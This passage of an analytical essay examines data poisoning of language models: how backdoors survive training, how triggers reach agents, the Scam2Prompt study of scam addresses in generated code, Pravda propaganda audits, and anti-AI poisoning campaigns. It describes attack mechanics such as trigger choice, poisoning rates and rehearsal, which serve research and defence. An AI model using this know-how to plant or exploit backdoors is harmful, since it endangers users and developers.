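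The fixed corpus also affects the finding about model size. In the table of success rates, larger models are much more vulnerable, and according to the paper, frontier models should be at least as vulnerable as the largest one tested. But all the models trained on the same amount of data, which gave the smallest about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Companies usually train larger models on more data, and if that extra data dilutes the poison, it could cancel some of the trend.

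### Getting the trigger to the model

A backdoor that survives has no effect until someone's input contains the trigger. An attacker who wants to steal a chatbot's hidden instructions can type the trigger into the chat, but one who wants to harm other users has to get the trigger into their input.

One solution is to put the trigger in material the agent will read. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this by placing the trigger, a rare string, in a short block of text, such as a log excerpt or a colleague's message, and appending the block to an unrelated task. Putting the string at a random point in the task itself worked about equally well, with a success rate of 12.5% at 32 attempts, compared with 10.5% for the appended block.

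This solution requires the attacker to get poison into the training data and then, months or years later, get text into the input of the finished agent. Someone who can do the second could also try prompt injection, which needs no poison.

The other solution is to choose a trigger that victims type themselves, such as a file path containing the name of a company whose systems they work with. The attacker doesn't need to know the layout of the victim's files, because the backdoor also worked on paths that were not in the poison documents. After the first stage of post-training, the success rate with 32 attempts was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths from the poison documents.

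The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% against 10.5%, partly reflects the different tasks used to test them. The tests for the natural trigger were setup requests. One asked the agent to set up a group of servers with a remote setup script, and for such a request, downloading and running a script is close to the right answer. The tests for the rare string were tasks such as searching files or checking logs, and the researchers had removed requests to download or install anything, so the attacker's command was much more out of place.

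As a control, the researchers tested poisoned models on ordinary terminal tasks without a trigger, but they don't describe testing the same setup requests with a neutral path. Some of the 92.7% may therefore come from the setup request itself rather than the company's name. A backdoor that fired on many setup requests would reach more victims but would also be much easier to notice.

An attacker also can't control when a natural trigger appears, so the backdoor could fire for a tester at the company that made the model as easily as for a victim.

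### The poisoner moves first

In all these experiments, the people who wrote the poison also ran the training. A real attacker has to publish the poison before the developer has settled on a model design, filters or post-training, and can't change the copy a crawler has already made. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of both persistence studies, said in a podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), that the poisoner "must necessarily go first" and has to predict what model someone will train on the data a year later.

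Carlini was talking about tools that add faint noise to pictures so that models can't learn from them properly. Artists use some of these tools to protect their style, and others are meant to defeat face recognition. The best evidence for his argument is a study he co-wrote on the second kind, *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021).

The study tested two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, which people use to "cloak" photos before posting them. The tools calculate small pixel changes that mislead known face-recognition models, in the hope that the same changes will mislead other models. A company that collects the cloaked photos then has a distorted record of the person's face, so its system should fail to recognize them in an ordinary photo.

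The tools worked against an older recognition model, which misidentified 55% to 77% of ordinary photos of people who had cloaked their online pictures, compared with 8% for people who had not. But the company can respond after it has the photos, and the researchers tested two ways of doing so.

The first was to wait for a better model. An updated version of Fawkes caused errors in every test on the model it was designed to defeat but failed against two newer designs. LowKey worked against one of those two but failed against a recognition model built on CLIP, which OpenAI released the same month LowKey came out. None of these models had been trained to resist cloaking.

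The second was to adapt to the cloaks. The cloaking tools were public, so the researchers ran them on photos of other people and trained a model to treat the cloaked and ordinary versions alike. The error rate for people who used cloaks dropped to the same level as for everyone else.

Users could not recover by switching to a better tool, because the company already had their old photos. When half of a person's photos had the original Fawkes cloak and half had the update, the model that the update was designed to fool made errors only 6% of the time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that there can be no arms race, since the company can always apply new methods to old photos. They note that the order is reversed in attacks on a finished model, where the developer has to commit to a defense first and the attacker can then adapt to it.

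Text backdoors differ from cloaks in two ways that favor the attacker. First, a text backdoor relies on a plain association between a trigger and a payload, which any capable language model could learn, while a cloak relies on precise pixel changes that may not affect a different model. In the same interview, Carlini described basic poisoning as very simple, with the attacker repeating a false caption until the model learns it. Second, a poisoner can benefit if just one popular model learns the backdoor, but a cloak has to work against every future model because the company needs only one success to identify the person.

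The developer can still inspect the data afterwards, so Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored." Anthropic adds that attackers also have to design poison that resists post-training.

The 2026 agent study is evidence against part of this argument. It assumed an attacker who did not know the model's design, how the model splits text into tokens, or its chat format, and the stated rules still worked. The attacker also has less to decide in advance than it seems, because the poison fixes the trigger and the address of the script, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, even after the model's release.

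But the same study also shows that an attack could fail if the attacker chose the wrong kind of poison. The researchers could try two kinds and see which one survived. An attacker who had followed the 2024 study and published only conversations would have had almost no success with this payload, and would have found out only after the model's release. An attacker could rehearse on a smaller scale, since pretraining the four-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 graphics processors. It is not known how well such a rehearsal would predict the result for a much larger model with different data and post-training. All the models in the study came from one family and went through the same recipe.

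Developers are in a better position to find out whether a backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates. The developers would know each trigger and could check after every stage of training whether it still worked.

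## Has malicious data been found to affect a deployed model?

Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could poison image datasets by buying expired domains, then checked whether anyone had already done so. They found only a domain speculator who served advertisements. The significance of this result depends on what the search could have missed.

### Searching for swapped images

The researchers used registration records to find domains that had changed owner, and compared the current images with the originals. Harmless resizing changes an image's cryptographic hash but usually has little effect on its CLIP embedding.

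The researchers still had the original Conceptual Captions pictures, so they could use both methods. The embeddings identified only the speculator. The hashes flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let their registrations lapse and re-encoded their pictures.

For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the embeddings of the original pictures. They compared these with pictures they downloaded in April and August 2022, and counted a picture as changed if the similarity was below 0.99, where 1 means no change. By August, 183 million of the roughly 400 million pictures had changed, on 4.2 million of 5.6 million domains. Since most domains had at least one changed picture, they could inspect only a sample, which included the 700 domains with the most changes. In it they found domains still held by their original owners, domains for sale and removed pictures,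 but nothing malicious.

This sample would probably have exposed an attacker who replaced pictures in bulk. But Carlini and Terzis needed only three poison images in three million for their targeted attack, and the search of Conceptual Captions skipped domains with ten or fewer images. A backdoor patch covering less than 1% of a picture might also leave the similarity above 0.99. If an attacker served poison for a few weeks between the two downloads and then restored the originals, neither download would contain the poison. The search also covered datasets rather than models, so even a match would have shown only that people could download the poison.

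### A theft in November 2024

A stronger candidate involves code that chatbots write. Programs use online services through an application programming interface, or API, which accepts requests at a web address. A fraudster can set up a fake API and publish documentation for it to get programmers to send it money or passwords. If a chatbot puts the fake address into a program, the user may never look at the address.

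On 21 November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported losing about $2,500 to a script that ChatGPT had written. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the case in *Scam2Prompt* from the trader's published chat. The trader wanted a script to buy a token on Solana, a blockchain network. ChatGPT's first script was for a different blockchain, and its second was harmless but generic. When the trader added that the script had to buy through the trading site Pump.fun, ChatGPT wrote one that sent the private key of the trader's wallet to a fraudulent API.

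A private key is a secret number that gives its holder complete control of a wallet. Honest services don't ask for it, because the user's own computer can sign a transaction without revealing the key. The script openly sent the key. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, a German news report on the theft, a comment in the code marked the data to be sent, and the private key came right after it. The script also contained errors, and the trader debugged it with ChatGPT several times without questioning the address. The wallet was empty within 30 minutes of the trader running the final version.

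Many people blamed the theft on poisoning. Azuma (2024) reports in *I never expected that AI stole my wallet* that Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, called it an "AI poisoning attack". Azuma, however, thought the model had probably learned from fraudulent pages during training.

The evidence suggests that the fraudulent domain came from a web search instead. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot includes a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had just run a search. Yu noted that the domain was only two months old. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of the training data for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If ChatGPT was running either model, the domain did not exist when OpenAI collected the data.

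The theft therefore most likely resulted from retrieval poisoning. Chen and colleagues instead present it as an example of malicious content absorbed in training, although their own study excludes search results.

### Who were the fraudsters trying to reach?

Chen and colleagues found that the fraudsters had spread documentation for their API across GitHub, Stack Exchange, Medium and Postman, a site where programmers share APIs. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, a 2025 article by the internet security company Netcraft, describes tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories that promoted it. The fake GitHub accounts behind the repositories had biographies, profile pictures and a credible coding history.

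Netcraft concludes that the fraudsters designed these accounts for "AI training pipelines". It found at least five programmers who had copied the malicious code into public projects, some of which showed signs of the use of AI coding tools. But a biography and a profile picture would also reassure a person looking for a trading bot, and the five programmers may have found the code through an ordinary search. SC Media describes the campaign more cautiously, as an attempt to poison either the training data or the search functions of coding assistants.

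The wording of the documentation doesn't settle the question either. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues show that it closely matched the trader's request. Both mention Solana, Pump.fun and buying tokens. They suggest this match led ChatGPT to the address. But website owners have long filled pages with likely search terms to attract visitors from search engines, so the same text could serve all three audiences.

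The fraudsters probably weren't mainly targeting pretraining, because it would have taken too long. A fraudster with a new domain can start stealing from human visitors and search users at once, but would have to wait months or longer for a model trained on the pages. By August 2025, the operation had moved to another domain, so a model that had memorized the first one could have sent victims to an address the fraudsters had largely abandoned. The fraudsters also seem to have made money without waiting for a new model. Azuma reports that a wallet thought to be the attacker's had received more than $100,000 by the time of the theft.

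Pump.fun would still have been a good subject for a poisoner to target. It had no official trading API, so there were few legitimate pages to contradict the fraudulent ones. Experiments with rare triggers suggest that clean data on a subject dilutes poison. If so, a few hundred poisoned documents would have the most effect on subjects like this one, where clean data is scarce.

### Testing models with scam sites

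To find out whether the theft was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues started with two databases of known scam addresses, which together had about 307,000 entries. They found 28,570 pages that were still online and readable. They gave the text of each page to three language models, which wrote a total of 265,114 prompts with programming requests that someone might make about the page's subject.

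They then gave the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, with web search off, and extracted every web address from the resulting code. They checked the addresses with three commercial scam detectors and counted a program as malicious if at least one detector flagged an address in it. On average, 4.24% of programs were malicious, with rates from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which model wrote the prompts and which wrote the code.

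This is strong evidence that deployed models put scam addresses into code without searching the web. But 4.24% is not the rate a programmer should expect in ordinary use, because models wrote every prompt from a scam page. The researchers had told them to use several of the page's keywords and to write prompts that were likely to lead a language model to that page.

All four models wrote malicious code for 3,150 prompts, but 1,991 of those prompts (63%) mentioned a known scam address. In those cases, the models may have copied the address from the prompt. That is still dangerous, but it is weak evidence about the training data.

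### Why the later figures are so high

The researchers built a benchmark from those 3,150 prompts. They kept all 1,159 prompts that did not mention a known scam address and a random 400 of those that did. Three people reviewed the prompts and removed 182 that were not realistic programming requests, which left 1,377. The researchers then tested seven models released in 2025, with one answer per prompt.

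| Model | Malicious code, all 1,377 prompts | Malicious code, 1,035 prompts without a known scam address | Prompts blocked by content filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
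| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

These rates are far worse than 4.24% because of the choice of prompts. The benchmark contains only prompts on which four earlier models had all failed, and only 1.2% of the original prompts met that condition. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how a new model would do on the full set of prompts.

If DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on 47.3% of the 3,150 prompts and on none of the rest, its failure rate on the full set would be about 0.6%. It would surely fail on some of the others too, so the true rate is higher, but how much higher can't be estimated from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues describe their results as stress-test rates, not estimates of how often the problem occurs in normal use.

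A second test of GPT-4o also shows the effect of selection. The benchmark included only prompts on which GPT-4o had failed, but when the researchers ran them again in November 2025, it failed on only 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model since the first test. Chance may also have contributed, since the researchers acknowledge that hosted models can give different answers even at settings meant to prevent this, and selecting only failures keeps the prompts on which a model was unlucky. The rates of 43% to 47% for four of the newer models are close to GPT-4o's own rate on the second test.

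The benchmark is more useful for comparing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because its filter blocked two in five prompts. On the 637 prompts that all seven models answered with code, Gemini's rate was 22.3%, not significantly different from GPT-5's 25.6%. The other five models had rates from 41.4% to 49.1%.

### Did the models remember the addresses or guess them?

Chen and colleagues conclude that scammers' pages have contaminated training data on a large scale. But a model could also produce a scam address it has never seen. For example, if a prompt asks for a program that uses the API of a company called SnailPay, a model that doesn't know the name can still guess "api.snailpay.com", because many real services follow that pattern. If a fraudster owns the domain, the detectors will flag the guess.

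Many prompts in the benchmark make it easy to guess a scam address. Examples in the *Scam2Prompt* slides include a request to automate flight check-in through a named travel site and another to connect to a named online shop's payment system. These prompts count as containing no scam address, but the name in each could be enough to construct one.

The address in the worked example in the paper's appendix also looks like a guess. The prompt included the service's name, which ended in ".IO" and was therefore already a valid web address. The scam database listed a different, slightly longer domain. All four original models wrote an address on the shorter domain, which they could have copied from the prompt. Six of the seven newer models did the same, and GPT-5 refused. Grok Code Fast 1 added a comment that the address was "assumed" and that the user should check it against the service's documentation.

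All four models also produced the same 2,029 malicious domains, but only 1,119 identical full addresses. Chen and colleagues take the shared domains as a sign that different companies had trained on the same scam pages. But the models had all received the same prompts, with the same names in them, so they would also agree on many domains if they were guessing. They differed most in the rest of the address, which a name doesn't reveal. This pattern favors guessing but doesn't prove it, because a model could also remember a domain and invent the rest.

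Dates also suggest that some models guessed a malicious address from the site's name. One benchmark prompt is a request for market data on the probability of Donald Trump ending the war in Ukraine within 90 days, so the scam page was probably written after the US election of November 2024. The training data of the first four models ended between October 2023 and August 2024, yet all four produced a malicious address. The site could have existed earlier with different content, but a guess is a simpler explanation.

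Tests by Chen and colleagues turned up 62 active scam domains that MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, confirmed and added to its blocklist. Because the models' training data ended by August 2024, the researchers infer that these sites had probably been active for more than a year. This follows only if the models learned the addresses in training, which is the point in question. If the models guessed the addresses, the fraudsters could have registered them after the training data ended.

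Other tests confirm that models often guess addresses. Netcraft asked models from the GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the accounts of 50 well-known brands. Of the 97 domains in their answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, five belonged to unrelated businesses and 28 were unregistered or inactive. Models can give these wrong answers without being poisoned, but a fraudster could register many of the unregistered domains.

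Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research group, found fraudsters doing so in 2026. It gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands, and designed many of the prompts to make the models invent details. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, of which 0.6% were already known to be malicious. They also invented about 250,000 domains that nobody had registered, and the researchers watched to see who would buy them.

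On 8 March 2026, both models produced addresses on an unregistered domain that resembled a postal service's online shop. On 31 March, someone registered the domain and put up a fake shop to steal payment details. The models were released in April and June 2025, so they can't have learned about this scam in training. In another case, 51 days passed between the output and the registration.

These cases prove that a model can name a scam site before the site exists. They don't show how many of the addresses in *Scam2Prompt* arose that way, or that the fraudsters got the names from a model. The files for the fake shop showed that its maker had used an AI coding assistant to build it, but not to choose the name, and a fraudster can think of adding "login" to a brand without help. One fraudster registered a fake bank domain 11 months before the researchers' models produced the same name.

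The models could still have memorized some of the addresses in *Scam2Prompt* from their training data. The web contains scam pages, and filters that check format and writing style would not reliably remove them. An address with an unusual ending that doesn't appear in the prompt would be better evidence of memorization, because a model would be unlikely to guess it. Researchers could also compare each domain's registration date with the end of the model's training data, or ask the model about invented companies and see how often its guesses follow the same pattern. The paper reports neither test. None of the 14 models in the study has public training data, so Chen and colleagues could not look for the addresses there.

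A malicious address can harm the person running the code whether the model remembered it or guessed it. General-purpose safety filters rarely catch such code. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of about 3,450 malicious programs, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check each address, its rate on the benchmark fell from 50.0% to 29.4%. They recommend checking every generated address against scam blocklists, which would stop known scams but not newly registered scam domains.

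### Incidents in 2026

Reports from 2026 still attribute harmful chatbot answers to poisoning. In June, Futurism reported that ChatGPT had recommended fake online shops imitating Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer. The company had gone into administration in January and no longer had its own website. According to Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores*, researchers suspect "AI poisoning".

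Search is again the more likely route. A search can find a new shop as soon as it is online, but for the shop to be in a model's training data, the developer would have had to collect new data, train on it and release the result within a few months. Netcraft had already seen Perplexity, an AI search engine, return a fake site through search. When asked for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, it listed a fake page, hosted on a free service, above the real one.

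The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also has an entry on the invented domains, *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026). The entry, which has an AI-generated summary, attributes the attacks to models that invent addresses, not to poisoned data.

### Applying the four tests

None of these candidates passes all four tests for poisoning in the wild.

| Candidate | Intent to influence a model | Entry into training data | Effect on the deployed model | Benefit to the planter |
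|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resold image domain | No | Likely for later downloads | Unknown | No known benefit through a model |
| Theft through ChatGPT, 2024 | Alleged | Unlikely | Unlikely, as search explains the answer | About $2,500, probably through search |
| Scam addresses in *Scam2Prompt* | Unknown | Plausible for some | Harmful output, but cause unknown | Unknown |
| Domains registered after models invented them, 2026 | No planted data | No | No | Possible, but not through poisoning |
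| Fake Russell & Bromley shops, 2026 | Suspected | Unlikely | Unlikely, as search explains the answer | Possible, probably through search |

*Scam2Prompt* comes closest to showing that malicious data affected a deployed model, because web search can't explain its results and it covers models that many people used. The models' developers could find out whether the malicious data was in their training data by searching it for the flagged domains. To show that the data had an effect, they would also have to show that a model trained without the pages containing an address produces that address less often or not at all.

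Even then, the fraudster's intent would remain uncertain, because scam sites also make money from human visitors. A memorized address would be evidence of poisoning only if the fraudster had also planted text for models to learn.

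## Do propaganda networks and anti-AI campaigns count?

The intent behind a scam site is hard to judge because the site also makes money from human visitors. But some propagandists and protesters openly say they want to change what AI models tell people. It is less clear whether their campaigns have changed any model's weights or only the pages that trained models read when they search.

### The Pravda network

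The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites, according to UNITED24 Media, and mass-translates articles from pro-Kremlin sources. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Few people seem to read the sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that the operators have another audience in mind. Sadeghi and Blachez also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His talk is only indirect evidence of the Pravda operators' aims.

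NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each story with a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33% of the 450 answers and debunked it in 48%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. ("Grooming" here means flooding the web with text so that chatbots will learn or find it.) They used 13 prompts in English. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned false claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. They entered each prompt into the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT, Copilot,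 Gemini and Grok, four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited Pravda in support of a false claim.

Several differences in method could explain the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated users trying to spread the story, which few ordinary readers do. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accuse it of using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters. They also say it counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, so outsiders can't rerun the audit to check how much each difference matters.

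All 34 citations of Pravda came in answers to the narrow prompts rather than the ones about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore attribute the citations mainly to data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. They argue that if Pravda had successfully groomed the models, its sites would have turned up in answers to all kinds of prompts.

This is good evidence that chatbots cite Pravda when a search finds nothing better, but it is a poor test of whether their training data was poisoned. A citation normally shows what a chatbot has just retrieved, and a model that had learned a false claim could repeat it without naming a source. Poisoning would also be easier on subjects with little coverage, because clean data on a subject seems to dilute the poison. A poisoned model might therefore make most of its errors on those same subjects.

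The false answers and the citations also came mostly from different chatbots. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the citations came from Copilot. The researchers did not trace Gemini's errors to a source. Gemini could have learned the claims in training, found them on other websites or accepted the question's premise.

### Audits from 2026

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, again conducted with NewsGuard, of six chatbots with web access. Asked about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, the chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, especially Microsoft Bing's.

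GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. But GDI, which tracks disinformation, deliberately chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage, and the 70% includes answers that attributed the claim to Russian officials and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34% (28% and 48% of the answers that repeated the claim).

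*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study by a NATO-accredited research center, collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Pravda accounted for only 1% of those citations, and openly Russian state media and institutions for most of the rest. The citations did not become more common before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign.

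Their results also complicate the data-void explanation, because hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. But the two studies measured different things. An assistant can cite a Russian ministry for an accurate statement, and the answers in the Latvian study were generally factual.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes the newest and by far the largest audit. A system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and five leading models gave nearly 90,000 answers, about three from each model per question. Fewer than 10% of answers to the questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower still on ordinary questions about Ukraine. Some models occasionally cited Pravda, but they cited reliable news sources far more often.

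| Audit | Questions | Systems tested | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 Pravda stories, each asked in three ways | 10 | 450 | 33% repeated the false story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them on narrow claims | 4 | 416 | 5% supported a false claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories, each asked in two ways | 6 | 180 | About 25% failed to debunk the story |
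| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 2 | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, some with a warning |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | Latvian election | 4 | 18,263 | 34.6% of answers in Russian cited hostile-state sources |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with propaganda, even on questions drawn from it |

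The rates depend so heavily on the choice of questions that they can't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026. Greene and Shapiro provide the best estimate for an ordinary user asking about Ukraine. None of the rates measures poisoned training, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat propaganda it was never trained on.

### How to separate training from retrieval

The simplest test is to turn off web search and ask the question again, as Chen and colleagues did in *Scam2Prompt*. If the false claim disappears, the chatbot was probably repeating a page it had just found.

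If the claim remains, the model may have learned it or may just be agreeing with the user. For example, NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. A model that had never been trained on the story could still invent a reason. A careful tester would therefore also ask about equally specific false claims that nobody has published. If the model accepts both kinds equally often, its answers are not evidence of poisoning.

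Dates also help show whether a chatbot could have learned a story in training, because a model's training data can't cover events that happened after the developer collected it. NPR's false stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and NewsGuard asked the chatbots its questions in mid-July, so some of the stories were almost certainly too recent for any of the chatbots to have trained on.

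Running the test only with search on could miss poisoning, because a search can bring up a fact check that corrects what the model learned. The chatbot would then give a good answer despite its poisoned weights.

A second test compares a model trained before the planted text appeared with one trained afterwards, both with search off. The newer model will also differ in size, filtering and post-training, so the tester needs the unpublished false claims again as a control:

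effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Here P is the share of answers that accept the planted claims, C is the share that accept the control claims, and 1 and 2 stand for the older and newer models. Suppose the gardener has spread the claim that snails avoid lettuce. If the share of answers accepting her claim rises from 4% to 12%, while the share accepting similar unpublished claims rises from 4% to 9%, the newer model accepts such claims more often in general, and only three of the eight percentage points could be due to her pages. Even those three points could have another cause, such as other people repeating the claim in good faith.

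In an experiment that resembles the first test, GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). Claude may have learned the claims in training, but it could also have found them on other sites, because it could still search the rest of the web. GDI also cautions that 34 answers are too few to show a difference.

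### Propaganda in the training data

Pravda's operators own their sites, so they don't need to slip comments onto other people's pages, as in HALFLIFE. They also publish site maps that help crawlers find every article. By November 2025, Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab, a research group that studies influence operations, is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

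If these pages survived filtering at the same rate as the Olmo 3 data, about 4%, some 1,600 would reach a training set. DFRLab points out that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. But that backdoor had a rare trigger. Pravda writes mostly about subjects that thousands of other outlets cover, and there the share of poisoned text probably matters more than the number of documents.

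To look for signs that a model had trained on an article, DFRLab entered the article's first sentence and checked whether the model continued it word for word. It used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had pretrained but not yet turned into a chatbot. DFRLab could not test Pravda this way because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later.

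The model did reproduce, almost verbatim, a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT that promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers recovered nothing from that site. A model therefore won't necessarily memorize an archived page, or even train on it.

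The recited RT article is strong evidence that the article entered Meta's training data, whether from Common Crawl or from a copy elsewhere. It is weak evidence that the article affected the model's answers, because a model that can continue an article from its first sentence may not endorse it when a user asks a question. RT also publishes for human readers, so the article may not have been an attempt to influence models.

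There is better evidence that ordinary state media affect what models say. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, including searches of open training data, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. Princeton SPIA (2026) reports that state-scripted Chinese news was 41 times as common as Chinese-language Wikipedia in one large dataset derived from Common Crawl. The paper also found, in tests using the languages of 37 countries, that models' answers favored the government more in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

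*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* acknowledges that this comparison is only a correlation. In an article for Good Authority, the researchers add that none of the six studies could prove the claim alone, though they find the combination compelling. Together, the studies make a good case that governments have influenced commercial models through training data. But a government that scripts the news usually wants to persuade its own citizens, and Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, says that the influence on models is sometimes unintentional. There is therefore good evidence that state media entered training data and affected models, which is where the evidence on Pravda is thin, but only weak evidence that governments intended to influence the models.

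State media can also supply a large share of the web data in a small language without any special effort. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media supply up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. An outside poisoner could not expect to reach such a share in English.

Developers can remove some of this material if they look for it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes special filtering of Russian-language data, partly by topic, because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. A developer could also block Pravda's domains, but their claims can still reach the training data through other sources. In 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reported that Wikipedia articles cited the network as a source.

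### A false report of Donald Trump's death

The Reddit group r/poisonai had about 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it started, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison. Members post absurd news-style stories, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* explains that members hope AI companies will feed the stories to their models, which would show how readily models present falsehoods as fact. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts "clearly satire".

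The group's one well-known success came in June 2026. Its members had spread a joke that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June after Vice President JD Vance bit him. Users who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Trump was dead received an AI summary stating that he was. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) wrote that the group seemed to have fed misinformation into AI models. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data".

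The summary came from Search Assist, which, according to DuckDuckGo's help pages, scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a fake news article alongside an unrelated report from ABC News. The false story was therefore in the model's input when it wrote the answer, so the model need not have learned it in training.

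The timing also makes it very unlikely that the false answer came from training. News sites reported it by 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo fixed the answer soon afterwards, though it mostly relies on other companies' models and could not have retrained them itself.

The posts could still enter the training data of later models. A developer could easily exclude the whole group by name, but copies and fake articles on other sites would be harder to find. An enormous number of pages in which Trump is alive would also dilute the joke.

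### Poison Fountain

The organizers of Poison Fountain, the web service whose output Zhang and colleagues ran through public data filters, target model training itself. They launched it in January 2026 and say on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, explains that website owners hide links in their pages, and crawlers that follow the links receive a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The organizers reportedly work for large American AI companies.

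The intent behind Poison Fountain is clearer than in any other campaign, because human visitors are not supposed to see the material. The material could plausibly enter training data, since the public filters let through some of its text and most of its code. But nobody has shown that Poison Fountain made a released model worse, and when it launched, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many site owners would take part.

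The number of sites matters because the project is an attempt at availability poisoning. In the experiments by Halder and colleagues, the damage to a model's general ability depended on what share of its data was poisoned. An endless supply of faulty code does little if only a few sites serve it, since crawlers usually limit how many pages they take from one site.

### Nightshade

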